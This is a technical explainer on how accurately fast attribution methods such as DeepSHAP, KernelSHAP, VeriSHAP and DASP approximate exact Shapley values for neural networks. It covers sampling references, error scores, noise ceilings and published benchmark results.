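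*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for this program on small tabular networks with 100 baselines. The program took 4 seconds with 16 features and 9 seconds with 20. With 22, it ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics card.

One way around the limit is to explain fewer, larger pieces of the input. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) enumerated all coalitions of 14 words or word pieces for a language model and of 16 image patches for a vision transformer. Their tabular models, with up to 101 features, were ensembles of decision trees, for which TreeSHAP gives exact values quickly. These values can be used to test a sampling method, which works the same way on any model, but not DeepSHAP's rules for network layers.

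### Permutation sampling

The usual alternative is to average over some of the orders instead of all of them.

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random baseline from the background set.
2. Run the model on the baseline.
3. Switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in the chosen order, and run the model after each switch. Credit each change in output to the feature just switched.
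4. Repeat m times and average each feature's credits.

Each order of the d features takes d + 1 model runs and yields one contribution per feature. Even after a single order, the contributions satisfy completeness relative to the baselines drawn. The average over m orders is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, with standard error σᵢ/√m, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's contribution across draws. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many orders.

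In the parcel example, the storm's contribution against the ordinary-day baseline ranges from 1 to 3 days over the six orders, and σ is about 0.75. With 100 random orders, the standard error of the reference value is about 0.075. That is almost as large as DeepSHAP's error for the storm against the same baseline, which is 0.083. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of DeepSHAP's error takes about 8,000 orders.

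Noise in an unbiased reference makes a fast method look worse on average, because the expected squared gap between them is the method's true squared error plus the reference's squared standard error. For the storm with 100 orders, that is 0.0069 + 0.0056 = 0.0125, nearly twice the true squared error. If a study reports the standard error of its reference, readers can subtract its square from the squared gap.

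One way to reduce the noise with little extra computation is to follow each random order with its reverse. For the storm, the three possible pairs average 2.5, 2.5 and 2, which are much closer together than the single contributions. The variance is a fifth of that from two independent orders. Chen and colleagues report in their 2022 survey that this *antithetic* or *paired* sampling converges nearly as well as the best of several more complex schemes.

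For models with many features, the survey instead favours sampling each feature separately. This takes twice as many model runs per contribution, but the program can stop sampling early for features whose contributions barely vary. On a tree model with 280 features, methods that did this converged fastest.

### KernelSHAP and the price of regularization

KernelSHAP, from the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, estimates all the Shapley values at once by fitting a linear model to the coalition outputs. The linear model has one coefficient βᵢ per feature and predicts v(S) as β₀ plus the coefficients of the features in S. The fit minimizes

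Σ μ(S) × ( β₀ + Σ βᵢ − v(S) )², with μ(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ),

where the outer sum runs over every coalition except the empty and the full one, the inner sum runs over the features in S, and C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Two constraints force the linear model to match v exactly on the empty and full coalitions. With these weights, the best coefficients are the Shapley values.

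The regression for this parcel can be solved by hand. With three features, all six remaining coalitions have equal weight. The model outputs 2 for the storm alone, 1 for the holiday alone, 0 for express alone, 4 for storm and holiday, 1 for storm and express, and 0 for holiday and express. The best-fitting coefficients that sum to 3 are 2.33, 1.33 and −0.67, which are the Shapley values. The fit is imperfect, since it predicts 2.33 for the storm alone, where the model gives 2.

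When there are too many coalitions to enumerate, KernelSHAP samples them with probability proportional to μ(S) and fits the regression to the sample. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the estimate converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased at a finite sample size, so they measured the bias. Over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset, nearly all of the error came from variance. A variant that they proved unbiased had much higher variance, so they recommend the original. Their "true" values also came from sampling until convergence, so the experiment could not detect a bias smaller than the noise left in those values.

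The SHAP library's KernelExplainer adds a step that introduces bias. According to its documentation, since version 0.47.0 the default setting has selected the top ten features with a form of lasso regression, which drops weak predictors. The other features get a value of zero. Chen and colleagues write that such regularization reduces variance but adds bias.

For a linear model with 20 features that each contribute exactly 0.1, DeepSHAP correctly returns 0.1 for each. KernelSHAP with the default selection keeps only ten features and gives the rest zero. Because the total must still be 2, those ten get about 0.2 each. Scored against this reference, DeepSHAP would appear to be wrong by 0.1 on every feature. Raising the selection limit to the full number of features avoids the problem.

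KernelSHAP's default sample size is also small, at 2d + 2,048 coalition evaluations for d features. For 18 features that is 2,084 coalitions, less than 1% of the total. This may be enough for a quick explanation, but a study that uses KernelSHAP as its reference should set both options explicitly and report them.

### A "converged" reference can still be off

Researchers often report running a sampler until convergence, but they rarely check the result against exact Shapley values. Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021) did so in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*. They trained a network to classify clouds of 16 points as the letter X or I, and computed exact Shapley values for 100 clouds, moving absent points to the origin. They then ran permutation sampling with two budgets.

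| Method | Network evaluations per cloud | Rank correlation with exact values | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 65,538 | 1 | 0 |
| Sampling, "until convergence" | 32,000 | 0.95 | 0.0008 |
| Sampling, small budget | 512 | 0.54 | 0.034 |

The rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the points by attribution agree, and it equals 1 when they are identical. Sampling with half the computation of full enumeration still misordered some points. Most of the swaps were probably between points with similar or small values, because the squared error was tiny and a ranking score that gives more weight to important points was 0.9986. The large-sample reference was accurate enough for finding the most important points.

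The reference is less adequate for judging a fast method by rank correlation. A method that returned the exact Shapley values would score only about 0.95 against this reference, and about 0.54 against the reference with 512 evaluations. If a fast method and the exact values both have a correlation of 0.95 with the reference on some input, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from about 0.81 to 1. The test covers one small network and a single baseline, so the figures of 0.95 and 0.54 do not apply to other models. The number of evaluations a sampler needs depends on how much each feature's contribution varies.

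The usual stopping rule ends sampling when the largest standard deviation falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues warn that the remaining noise can still change the relative importance of features, and they suggest stopping only when further samples are very unlikely to change their order.

### Bounds instead of samples

VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues (2026), computes exact Shapley values for some networks without evaluating every coalition. It uses techniques from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs. It bounds the Shapley value of feature i as follows.

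1. Treat all coalitions of the other features as one group, called a branch. A branch fixes some features as present and some as absent, and leaves the rest undecided.
2. Let each undecided feature range over everything between its baseline and actual values, and push these ranges through the network layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed lower and upper bound on feature i's contribution to any coalition in the branch.
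3. Multiply the bounds by the branch's total Shapley weight. With r features fixed as present and s fixed in all, the weight is 1/((s + 1) × C(s, r)). This is the chance that, in a random order, feature i comes after all the features fixed as present and before all those fixed as absent.
4. Add up the weighted bounds over all branches. The Shapley value lies between the two sums.
5. Split the branches that contribute most to the gap between the sums, by making one undecided feature present in one half and absent in the other. Then repeat from step 2. A branch whose lower and upper bounds coincide needs no further splitting.

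The procedure bounds the storm's contribution relative to the ordinary-day baseline, starting with the holiday and express both undecided. h lies between 1 and 4 with the storm and between −2 and 1 without it, so the output without the storm lies between 0 and 1. The storm's contribution is therefore between 0 and 4.

Splitting on the holiday gives two branches of weight ½. If the holiday is present, h is never negative, with or without the storm, so the ReLU changes nothing and the storm contributes exactly 3. If the holiday is absent, the storm contributes 1 or 2, depending on express shipping. Its Shapley value is therefore between 2 and 2.5. Splitting the remaining branch on express shipping gives contributions of 1 with weight 1/6 and 2 with weight 1/3, for a total of 2.33. The algorithm did not have to evaluate the two coalitions with the holiday separately, because the model is linear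 across them.

The saving grows with the number of undecided features in a linear branch, and a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. In the worst case, however, the algorithm still ends up with every coalition in its own branch. (In practice it bounds the model's output on each branch and uses the result for all features at once.)

Boetius and colleagues ran VeriSHAP on 10 test inputs per dataset, with 100 baselines and a 600-second time limit. The table gives median times. "Within 1%" means the guaranteed error is at most 1% of the network's output.

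| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | failed | 25 s | 20 s | 17 s |
| Default | 23 | failed | 133 s | 132 s | 127 s |
| Auto | 25 | failed | 316 s | 213 s | 81 s |
| Steel | 27 | failed | failed | 322 s | 37 s |
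| Breast cancer | 30 | failed | failed | 322 s | 49 s |
| Annealing | 38 | failed | failed | failed | 269 s |
| Sonar | 60 | failed | failed | failed | 13 s |

Exact values are thus available for up to 25 features, or about 34 million coalitions. The result for Sonar, with 2⁶⁰ coalitions, is an impressive proof but a less useful reference. If 60 features shared the output evenly, each would get less than 2%, so a 10% guarantee cannot confirm the sign of most attributions. In a separate run on one Sonar input, the bounds narrowed to 1.13% within 400 seconds, which is still large compared with a typical share.

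The bounds never became tight on three more datasets, HepatitisC, LungCancer and Online News, which have 28, 56 and 58 features. Network size does not explain this, since the HepatitisC network had only two hidden layers of eight units. The width of the first bounds predicts well how many branches a network will need, so a user can recognize early when it will need too many. Running time also depends on the shape of the activation function. Computing exact values for a Mushroom network took 25 seconds with ReLUs and 670 seconds with tanh, which is smooth and has no linear pieces.

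VeriSHAP also computed exact values for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It could do this in 34 seconds for an 8 by 8 grid of pixel blocks, which has 2⁶⁴ coalitions, because the network's output is constant across many of them. The baseline was all zeros and much of an MNIST image is already black, so replacing many of the blocks with the baseline probably changed little or nothing. Exact values may be much harder to compute with a different baseline or a more detailed photograph.

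These exact values would make a good test for DeepSHAP and expected gradients on networks where enumeration is infeasible, but Boetius and colleagues did not run that test. Although they list DeepSHAP among existing estimators, their comparisons, including the extra ones in appendices E.7 and E.8, cover only KernelSHAP, LeverageSHAP, LinearMSR and TreeMSR, which all sample coalitions.

### Newer samplers

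When exact values can't be computed, a better sampler gives a more accurate reference for the same number of model runs. LeverageSHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), keeps KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions differently. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large coalitions. With 60 features, it is about 15 times as likely to draw a coalition of size 1 as one of size 30. LeverageSHAP picks every size with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. Musco and Witter prove that it gets a regression fit close to the best one with a number of model runs that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In their experiments, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, including the optimized version in the SHAP library. Boetius and colleagues found the same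 ranking when they compared the methods with VeriSHAP's exact values.

Paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with its complement, also improves these regressions. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on the statistics of the method, proves the benefit for KernelSHAP, and in its numerical example 256 samples already gave very accurate estimates on average. Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps. Any v splits into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The even part always has Shapley values of zero, and pairing separates it from the odd part in the regression. Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits a tree model to the sampled outputs to find the strongest odd interactions, then adds those to the regression.

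The sampler comparison used about 100 evaluations per feature. Its table includes the unbiased variant of KernelSHAP but not KernelSHAP itself. Two of the eight test models are neural networks.

| Sampler | Mean squared error, language model (14 tokens) | Mean squared error, vision transformer (16 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Permutation sampling | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
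| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

LeverageSHAP's error is between a third and a tenth of permutation sampling's, and OddSHAP's is about half of LeverageSHAP's. OddSHAP's gain was far larger on some tree models, where interactions among five or more features were largely negligible. On networks, most of the reduction in error comes from switching from permutation sampling to LeverageSHAP.

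### Mismatches that look like error

Even an exact reference value gives a misleading error if it isn't the quantity the fast method estimates. The most common mismatch is in the baselines. DeepSHAP's storm attribution, averaged over the ordinary-day and holiday baselines, differs by only 0.04 from the exact value for the same two baselines, but by 0.29 from the exact value for the ordinary-day baseline alone.

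It is easy to give two estimators different background data by accident. To save time, SHAP's documentation for KernelExplainer suggests replacing a large background set with a single reference value or a k-means summary (a few cluster centres that stand in for the data). A user who follows this advice for KernelSHAP but passes the full background set to DeepSHAP is comparing estimates of two different Shapley values. The baseline also needs checking when using published exact values, since Boetius and colleagues use all zeros for some experiments, the average input for others and 100 training samples for the rest.

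The choice of output can mislead in a similar way. A classifier usually computes a log-odds score, or logit, and then converts it to a probability. Suppose the logit is 0 at the baseline, and two features add 4 and 1 to it. The Shapley values of the logit are 4 and 1, a split of 80% to 20%. For the probability they are about 0.37 and 0.12, a split of 75% to 25%. DeepSHAP on the logit is exact here, but it would look wrong in both size and proportion if compared with Shapley values of the probability.

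KernelExplainer can convert its results to logits, but with a background set some mismatch remains because the library averages the probabilities over the baselines before converting. For two baselines with logits of 0 and 5, the average logit is 2.5, while the logit of the average probability is about 1.1. DeepSHAP on the logit starts from 2.5 and KernelSHAP from 1.1, so their attributions sum to different totals. Running both methods directly on the logit avoids this.

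For images, the mismatch is often between pixels and *superpixels*, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that enter or leave a coalition together. Grouping makes a reference feasible to compute, but a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values. For example, if the output is x₁x₂x₃, the baseline is all zeros and every input equals 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the first two features form a superpixel, there are only two players and each gets 1/2, so the superpixel's value is less than the 2/3 its features get separately.

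Summing DeepSHAP's or integrated gradients' values over the pixels of a group gives the same result as applying the method to the group as one feature. The sum is therefore the right number to compare with a superpixel reference, but the comparison measures error on the grouped problem. In the example, integrated gradients gives each pixel 1/3, which is exact, but gives the superpixel 2/3 instead of 1/2. This happens because grouping turns x₁x₂x₃ into a function of the same form as x₁²x₂, on which integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree. So a good or bad score on superpixels is weak evidence about the accuracy of a pixel-level map.

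## Which error scores are used, and what can each one hide?

For each input, a study compares the reference values with the fast estimates and summarizes the difference as a score. Some scores measure the size of the errors, while others measure only whether the features are in the right order. The same estimate can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so saying "DeepSHAP is close to the Shapley value" means little without naming the score.

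### Two estimates of the same four attributions

Suppose a model's output rises by 1 from baseline to input, and its four features have Shapley values of 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 and 0.00. Estimate A is (0.48, 0.50, 0.02, 0.00) and estimate B is (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01). Both estimates sum to 1, so both satisfy completeness.

Write φᵢ for the reference value of feature i, aᵢ for its estimate and d for the number of features. Three common scores measure the size of the errors:

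- *Mean squared error* (MSE) is (1/d) Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)².
- *Root mean squared error* (RMSE) is √MSE, which has the same units as the model's output.
- The *largest single error* is the maximum of |aᵢ − φᵢ| over all features.

Estimate A is off by 0.02 on two of the four features, so its RMSE is √(0.0008/4), or about 0.014. Estimate B is off by 0.40 on the first feature and 0.42 on the second, so its RMSE is 0.29.

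The other three scores compare rankings:

- *Spearman rank correlation* is 1 − 6 Σ Dᵢ² / (d(d² − 1)), where Dᵢ is the difference between feature i's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. (Features with equal values share their average position, and the score is then the ordinary correlation of the positions.)
- *Top-k overlap* is the number of features that appear among the first k in both rankings, divided by k.
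- *Normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG) comes from the evaluation of search engines. Go down the estimate's ranking, divide the reference value |φ| of the feature in position j by log₂(j + 1), and add up the results. Then divide by the total for the correct ranking. Mistakes near the top of the list cost the most.

| Score | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.014 | 0.29 |
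| MSE | 0.0002 | 0.084 |
| Largest single error | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Spearman | 0.8 | 1 |
| NDCG | 0.99 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |

Estimate A's values are nearly right, but it ranks the wrong feature first. Estimate B scores perfectly on every ranking measure but makes the first feature 15 times as important as the second, when the two are almost equal. The better estimate depends on whether a reader wants the amounts or only the order.

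Studies report different error scores, and the choice of score can change which method does better. Ancona and colleagues used RMSE and Spearman in their 2019 comparison of fast methods. Boetius and colleagues used the largest single error to compare samplers with their guaranteed bounds, and MSE to compare samplers with each other. Pölsterl and colleagues used MSE, Spearman and NDCG to test SVEHNN, a fast method that passes probability distributions over coalitions through the network instead of sampling coalitions one by one. On 16-point clouds, with 512 network evaluations each, permutation sampling had the lower MSE (0.034 against 0.044), but SVEHNN had the better Spearman (0.69 against 0.54) and NDCG (0.964 against 0.948).

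NDCG can also make a ranking look better than it is. In the same experiment, occlusion had an NDCG of 0.87 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. For the four features above, a random ranking averages an NDCG of 0.79, and even the worst possible ranking gets 0.58. An NDCG is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the score of a random ranking.

### When is an RMSE large?

RMSE is in the units of the network's output. An RMSE of 0.5 would therefore be tiny for one of the networks that Ancona and colleagues tested, which predicts a Parkinson's disability score between 0 and 176, but enormous for a classifier that outputs a probability. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) reports an RMSE for DeepSHAP of 1.311 on a yeast dataset and 0.701 on census data, but we can't conclude from these values that DeepSHAP does worse on yeast. RMSE can fairly compare several methods on the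 same network and inputs.

Dividing the error by the output change that the attributions add up to makes the units comparable. Boetius and colleagues similarly scaled their bounds by the network's output. Two problems remain after this scaling.

RMSE can hide a bad explanation when there are many features. Suppose d features share an output change of 1 equally, and an estimate is wrong by half of each share, too high on some features and too low on others. The RMSE is 0.5/d, which is 0.042 for 12 features and 0.0006 for 784 pixels, although both explanations are equally bad. Error as a percentage of the output change can become very large when the features' contributions nearly cancel. For network A, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the output changes by only 0.01 at the input (1.01, 1), so DeepSHAP's error of 0.5 on each feature is 5,000% of the output change.

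Dividing the total squared error by the sum of the squared Shapley values avoids both problems. This *relative squared error*, Σ (aᵢ − φᵢ)² / Σ φᵢ², is exactly 1 for an estimate of zero for every feature. Estimate A scores 0.002 and estimate B 0.70. DeepSHAP's attributions for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (1.01, 1) score 0.98, so by this measure they are barely better than estimating zero for every feature. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses this score for samplers on small neural networks.

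Some studies instead use cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of attributions point in the same direction and ignores their overall scale. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses it alongside Spearman correlation. Ignoring scale matters little for DeepSHAP, whose attributions already have the right total.

### One large error among many small ones

An average over many features can hide one very large error. With 784 pixels, an RMSE of 0.01 means that the squared errors sum to 784 × 0.0001 = 0.0784. A single pixel could account for all of that, with an error of √0.0784 = 0.28. If the output changed by 1, that error would be more than a quarter of the change. In general, with d features, the largest error can be up to √d times the RMSE.

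Completeness does almost nothing to prevent RMSE from hiding a large error on one pixel. It requires the errors to sum to zero, so an error of 0.28 on one pixel must be offset by errors totaling −0.28 on the others. Spread evenly over the other 783 pixels, the offsetting errors are each smaller than 0.0004 in magnitude and barely affect the RMSE. A study of images should therefore report the largest single error alongside the RMSE.

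Squared error can also be low when the ranking is useless, because two lists of scores that are all close to zero have a small MSE whatever their order. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP repeatedly with different random seeds on a model that classifies restaurant reviews. With 25 samples per review, the MSE between runs rounded to 0.00, but the Spearman correlation was 0.04.

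### Rankings and the features that do not matter

Spearman correlation gives every position in the ranking the same weight, but in most images and texts, most positions belong to features with almost no effect. Suppose 10 of 100 features matter and the other 90 have attributions near zero. If an estimate ranks the 10 important features correctly and shuffles the other 90 at random, its Spearman correlation averages 0.27, although nobody reading the explanation would notice a mistake.

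Exact zeros have the opposite effect. With a black baseline, both fast methods and the Shapley formula give every black pixel exactly zero, so they always agree on those pixels. If 80 of 100 pixels are black and the other 20 all have positive attributions, randomly shuffling those 20 attributions still gives an average Spearman correlation of 0.98. Leaving out the pixels that equal the baseline avoids this.

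Rank scores also depend on whether features are ranked by signed or absolute values. A signed ranking puts a feature that strongly lowered the output at the bottom, so a top-three comparison can leave it out. An absolute ranking puts the most influential features first but ignores the direction of their effect, so it needs a separate count of wrong signs. For example, a reference of (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) and an estimate of (0.4, 0.15, 0.05) have the same sum and the same absolute ranking. Spearman on absolute values is therefore 1, although the estimate has the wrong sign for the second feature. On signed values, Spearman is 0.5.

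Top-k overlap ignores the long tail of unimportant features, but it depends on how close the scores are around the cut-off. It also comes in several versions. Many papers report the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of features in both top-k sets divided by the number in either. If two top-three sets share two features, the overlap is 2/3 but the Jaccard index is 2/4. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) reports a Jaccard index of 0.74 for 20 runs of KernelSHAP on one input, but it divides the number of features that all 20 runs selected by the number that any run selected. Extra runs can lower this value but never raise it, so it is not comparable with an average over pairs of runs.

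Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that two explanations can be close in the size of their attributions but differ in which features rank highest. They reran KernelSHAP on the same loan-risk models and applicants, drawing a new background set of 100 people each time. They measured the distance between two explanations as √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²), which is √d times the RMSE, and compared it with the typical distance between randomly generated attributions. Almost no pair of runs was that far apart. But the top-three feature sets differed by more than a similar random threshold in 10% to 65% of pairs, depending on the model and how the background was drawn.

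The two thresholds come from different random models, so 0% and 65% are not directly comparable. A simpler measure is the share of pairs whose top feature differs, which was 42.9% for a transformer model with randomly drawn backgrounds. Some of this disagreement is not estimation error, because changing the background set also changes the Shapley values.

### One input at a time, or an average over many

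Most studies score each input separately and then average the scores, as Chen, Lou and colleagues do with RMSE. Pooling the squared errors of all inputs before taking the root gives a larger number. For two inputs with RMSEs of 0.01 and 0.29, the average is 0.15 and the pooled RMSE is 0.21. A few hard cases can dominate either figure. For one of the samplers in the experiments by Witter and colleagues, the mean relative squared error on Shapley values was about 470 times the first quartile, so medians and quartiles are more informative than a mean here.

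Averaging the attributions over inputs before scoring them is riskier, because errors on individual inputs can cancel. Suppose the Shapley values are (0.6, 0.4) for one input and (0.4, 0.6) for another, and the estimator returns (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). It ranks the wrong feature first both times, but the averages are (0.5, 0.5) for both methods, so the error score is zero.

*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) compared DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values on 14,000 data points, for a 12-input network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. For each method, the paper calculated how the inputs' attributions correlate with each other across the dataset, rather than scoring each point. The two patterns looked similar, and the paper concluded that the approximation did not change the interpretation. This supports conclusions about the dataset as a whole but is weak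 evidence about single explanations, since the correlations would stay the same even if DeepSHAP doubled every attribution of one input.

### The noise ceiling

The *noise ceiling* is the best score we can expect from a perfect estimate against a sampled reference. The idea is common in neuroscience, where researchers test how well a neural network predicts noisy brain recordings.

The highest correlation a fast method can be expected to reach with a sampled reference is √r, where r is the correlation between two independent runs of the sampler. Using r itself as the ceiling would be too strict, because both runs contain noise, while a perfect estimate contains none. Let s² be the variance of the true Shapley values across features, and e² the variance of the noise in one run. Then r = s²/(s² + e²), and the correlation between the exact Shapley values and one run is s/√(s² + e²), which is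 √r.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for brain recordings and warns that researchers often mistake r itself for the highest possible correlation. That sets the ceiling too low and makes an imperfect model look nearly perfect. For squared errors, if the expected squared difference between the exact values and one run is e², the expected squared difference between two runs is 2e², so the lowest RMSE to expect is the RMSE between runs divided by √2.

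The next table applies the formula to the restaurant reviews that Yang and colleagues studied. The ceilings are approximate because the formula is exact for ordinary correlation but not for Spearman.

| Sampler | Spearman between two runs | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.79 |
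| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A fast method with a Spearman correlation of 0.6 would be about as good as the test can detect against the 2,000-sample reference, but would clearly fail against permutation sampling. Averaging a reference method's two runs gives a better reference, with a correlation ceiling of √(2r/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the runs. For permutation sampling, that ceiling is about 0.96.

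The calculation assumes that the sampler is unbiased. Two runs can agree closely and both be wrong, for example if they share a poor background set. Hwang and colleagues found that summarizing the background with k-means made KernelSHAP much more stable from run to run. But on the loan data, explanations based on the k-means summary were three to eight times as far from the full-background explanations as those based on randomly drawn backgrounds.

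Expected gradients is also noisy, which lowers the ceiling further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how well networks predict human ratings of images, approximates the ceiling for two noisy measurements as √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. If two runs of expected gradients correlate at 0.90 and two runs of the reference at 0.84, the ceiling is about 0.87. DeepSHAP with a fixed background set has a reliability of 1, so its ceiling stays at 0.92.

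## How far off are the fast methods on ordinary trained networks?

Direct comparisons of DeepSHAP and expected gradients with accurate Shapley values are hard to find. In the paper that introduced DeepSHAP, Lundberg and Lee tested only KernelSHAP's accuracy, comparing it on decision trees with plain sampling and with LIME, which fits a simple model around one input. Two years later, Ancona and colleagues wrote that they knew of no exhaustive evaluation of how well the fast methods for neural networks approximate Shapley values, and their paper contains the main direct test.

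### Three networks and their references

Ancona and colleagues trained three networks of different kinds and chose a reference to suit the size of each input.

- **Parkinson's disease.** A dense network predicts a patient's disability score from 18 features: age, gender and 16 measurements of the voice. With so few features, exact Shapley values were feasible. Each of the 100 test inputs took 262,144 network runs, or about 26 million in all.
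- **DNA.** A network with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one dense layer looks for short patterns such as GATAA in sequences of 200 letters. The reference came from permutation sampling, with about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences.
- **Handwritten digits.** LeNet-5, a design from 1998 with two convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and three dense layers, classifies MNIST images of 784 pixels. The reference for 50 images again came from sampling, with about 6 million evaluations over four hours.

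The sampled references contain some noise. If one iteration on the DNA network is one network run, 800,000 iterations make about 4,000 random orders of the 200 letters, and the standard error of a letter's value is its σ divided by 63. The 6 million evaluations on MNIST could be the count for one image (about 7,600 orders) or for all 50 (about 150 orders each). The running times suggest the count is for one image. The DNA reference took 45 minutes, at roughly 15,000 runs a second. The MNIST reference took four hours, which is about 21,000 runs a second if each image took 6 million runs, but only about 400 a second if 6 million was the total.

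Ancona and colleagues scored seven methods against these references: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, occlusion, KernelSHAP without its regularization step, permutation sampling and their new method, DASP. Every method used a single baseline of zeros.

DeepSHAP is missing from that list because, with only one baseline, there is nothing to average and its results are the same as DeepLIFT Rescale's. (Another passage in the paper contradicts this by calling DeepSHAP a variant of RevealCancel, but the experiments treat it as Rescale.) Likewise, the results for integrated gradients also apply to expected gradients, since the two are identical with one baseline and unlimited draws.

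### How DASP works

Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) uses the fact that a feature is equally likely to arrive at any position in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average, over coalition sizes from 0 to d − 1, of the feature's mean contribution to a random coalition of that size. DASP estimates each mean without sampling coalitions.

1. For feature i and size k, imagine a random coalition of k of the other features. Each weighted sum in the first layer is then a random quantity, and a formula gives its mean and variance.
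2. Replace the true distribution of that sum with a bell curve (a Gaussian) that has the same mean and variance.
3. Pass the means and variances through the remaining layers. For a ReLU, for example, there is a formula for the mean and variance of a Gaussian whose negative part has become zero.
4. Do this with and without feature i. The difference between the two mean outputs is the estimated contribution at size k.
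5. Average over the sizes, or over a few evenly spaced ones to save time.

In the parcel example with the ordinary-day baseline, coalitions of sizes 0 and 2 involve no randomness, so DASP computes the storm's contributions of 2 and 3 exactly. At size 1, the coalition contains either the holiday or express shipping. With the storm, h is 4 or 1 and the true mean output is 2.5, while a Gaussian with the same mean and spread gives 2.53. Without the storm, h is 1 or −2 and the true mean output is 0.5, while the Gaussian gives 0.38. DASP therefore estimates a contribution of 2.15 at size 1, compared with the exact 2, and its average over the three sizes is 2.38.

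| | Storm | Holiday | Express | Sum | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSHAP | 2.25 | 1.50 | −0.75 | 3 | 0.118 |
| DASP | 2.38 | 1.46 | −0.65 | 3.19 | 0.077 |

DASP is closer than the Rescale rule on all three features, although its attributions have the wrong total. It uses approximate information about every coalition, while the Rescale rule uses exact information about only two.

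DASP needs a lot of computation for its extra accuracy. With d features and K coalition sizes, it handles K × d combinations, and passing means and variances through a layer takes about twice the work of an ordinary pass. With ten coalition sizes, a single 784-pixel image requires 7,840 combinations, while the Rescale rule needs three passes.

### What the 2019 test found

Ancona and colleagues plotted each method's RMSE and Spearman correlation against the number of network runs. They gave no table of scores, so the firm results are the rankings they describe in the text.

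On the Parkinson's network, DASP was closer to the exact values than the other biased methods (both DeepLIFT rules, integrated gradients and occlusion), even when it used only a few coalition sizes. Sampling eventually became more accurate than DASP, but only after many more network runs.

On the DNA network, the most accurate backpropagation method was a mixture of DeepLIFT's rules, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer. Only DASP and the samplers did better. DeepSHAP corresponds to Rescale in every layer, so using RevealCancel in the dense layer would have brought it closer to the reference with little extra computation. This result calls for some caution, because Shrikumar and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, had already recommended the mixture for this dataset. RevealCancel can also be less accurate than Rescale, as it was for the parcel.

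On MNIST, the gap between DASP and the other biased methods was again wide. The maps from backpropagation looked noisier than those from methods that change the input, and Ancona and colleagues suspect small local changes in the gradient are the cause. Occlusion gave some areas of the image too much or too little credit. If the images store black as zero, the black margin equals the baseline, which inflates the rank correlations relative to the agreement on the digit itself.

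KernelSHAP did worse than plain permutation sampling on MNIST. Ancona and colleagues speculate that its assumption of a linear model hurts more on complex networks. A poor linear fit makes the estimates noisier, although KernelSHAP without regularization still converges to the Shapley values. KernelSHAP may also do worse because it samples very small and very large coalitions too heavily, which LeverageSHAP corrects.

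Ancona and colleagues conclude that the backpropagation methods are "fast but coarse" approximators of Shapley values. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues also reports that DeepLIFT's estimates are more biased than DASP's, and presents this as a trade-off, because DeepLIFT accepts any baseline while DASP as published uses zeros. They think DASP could be adapted to other baselines, which it would need in order to estimate marginal Shapley values as DeepSHAP does.

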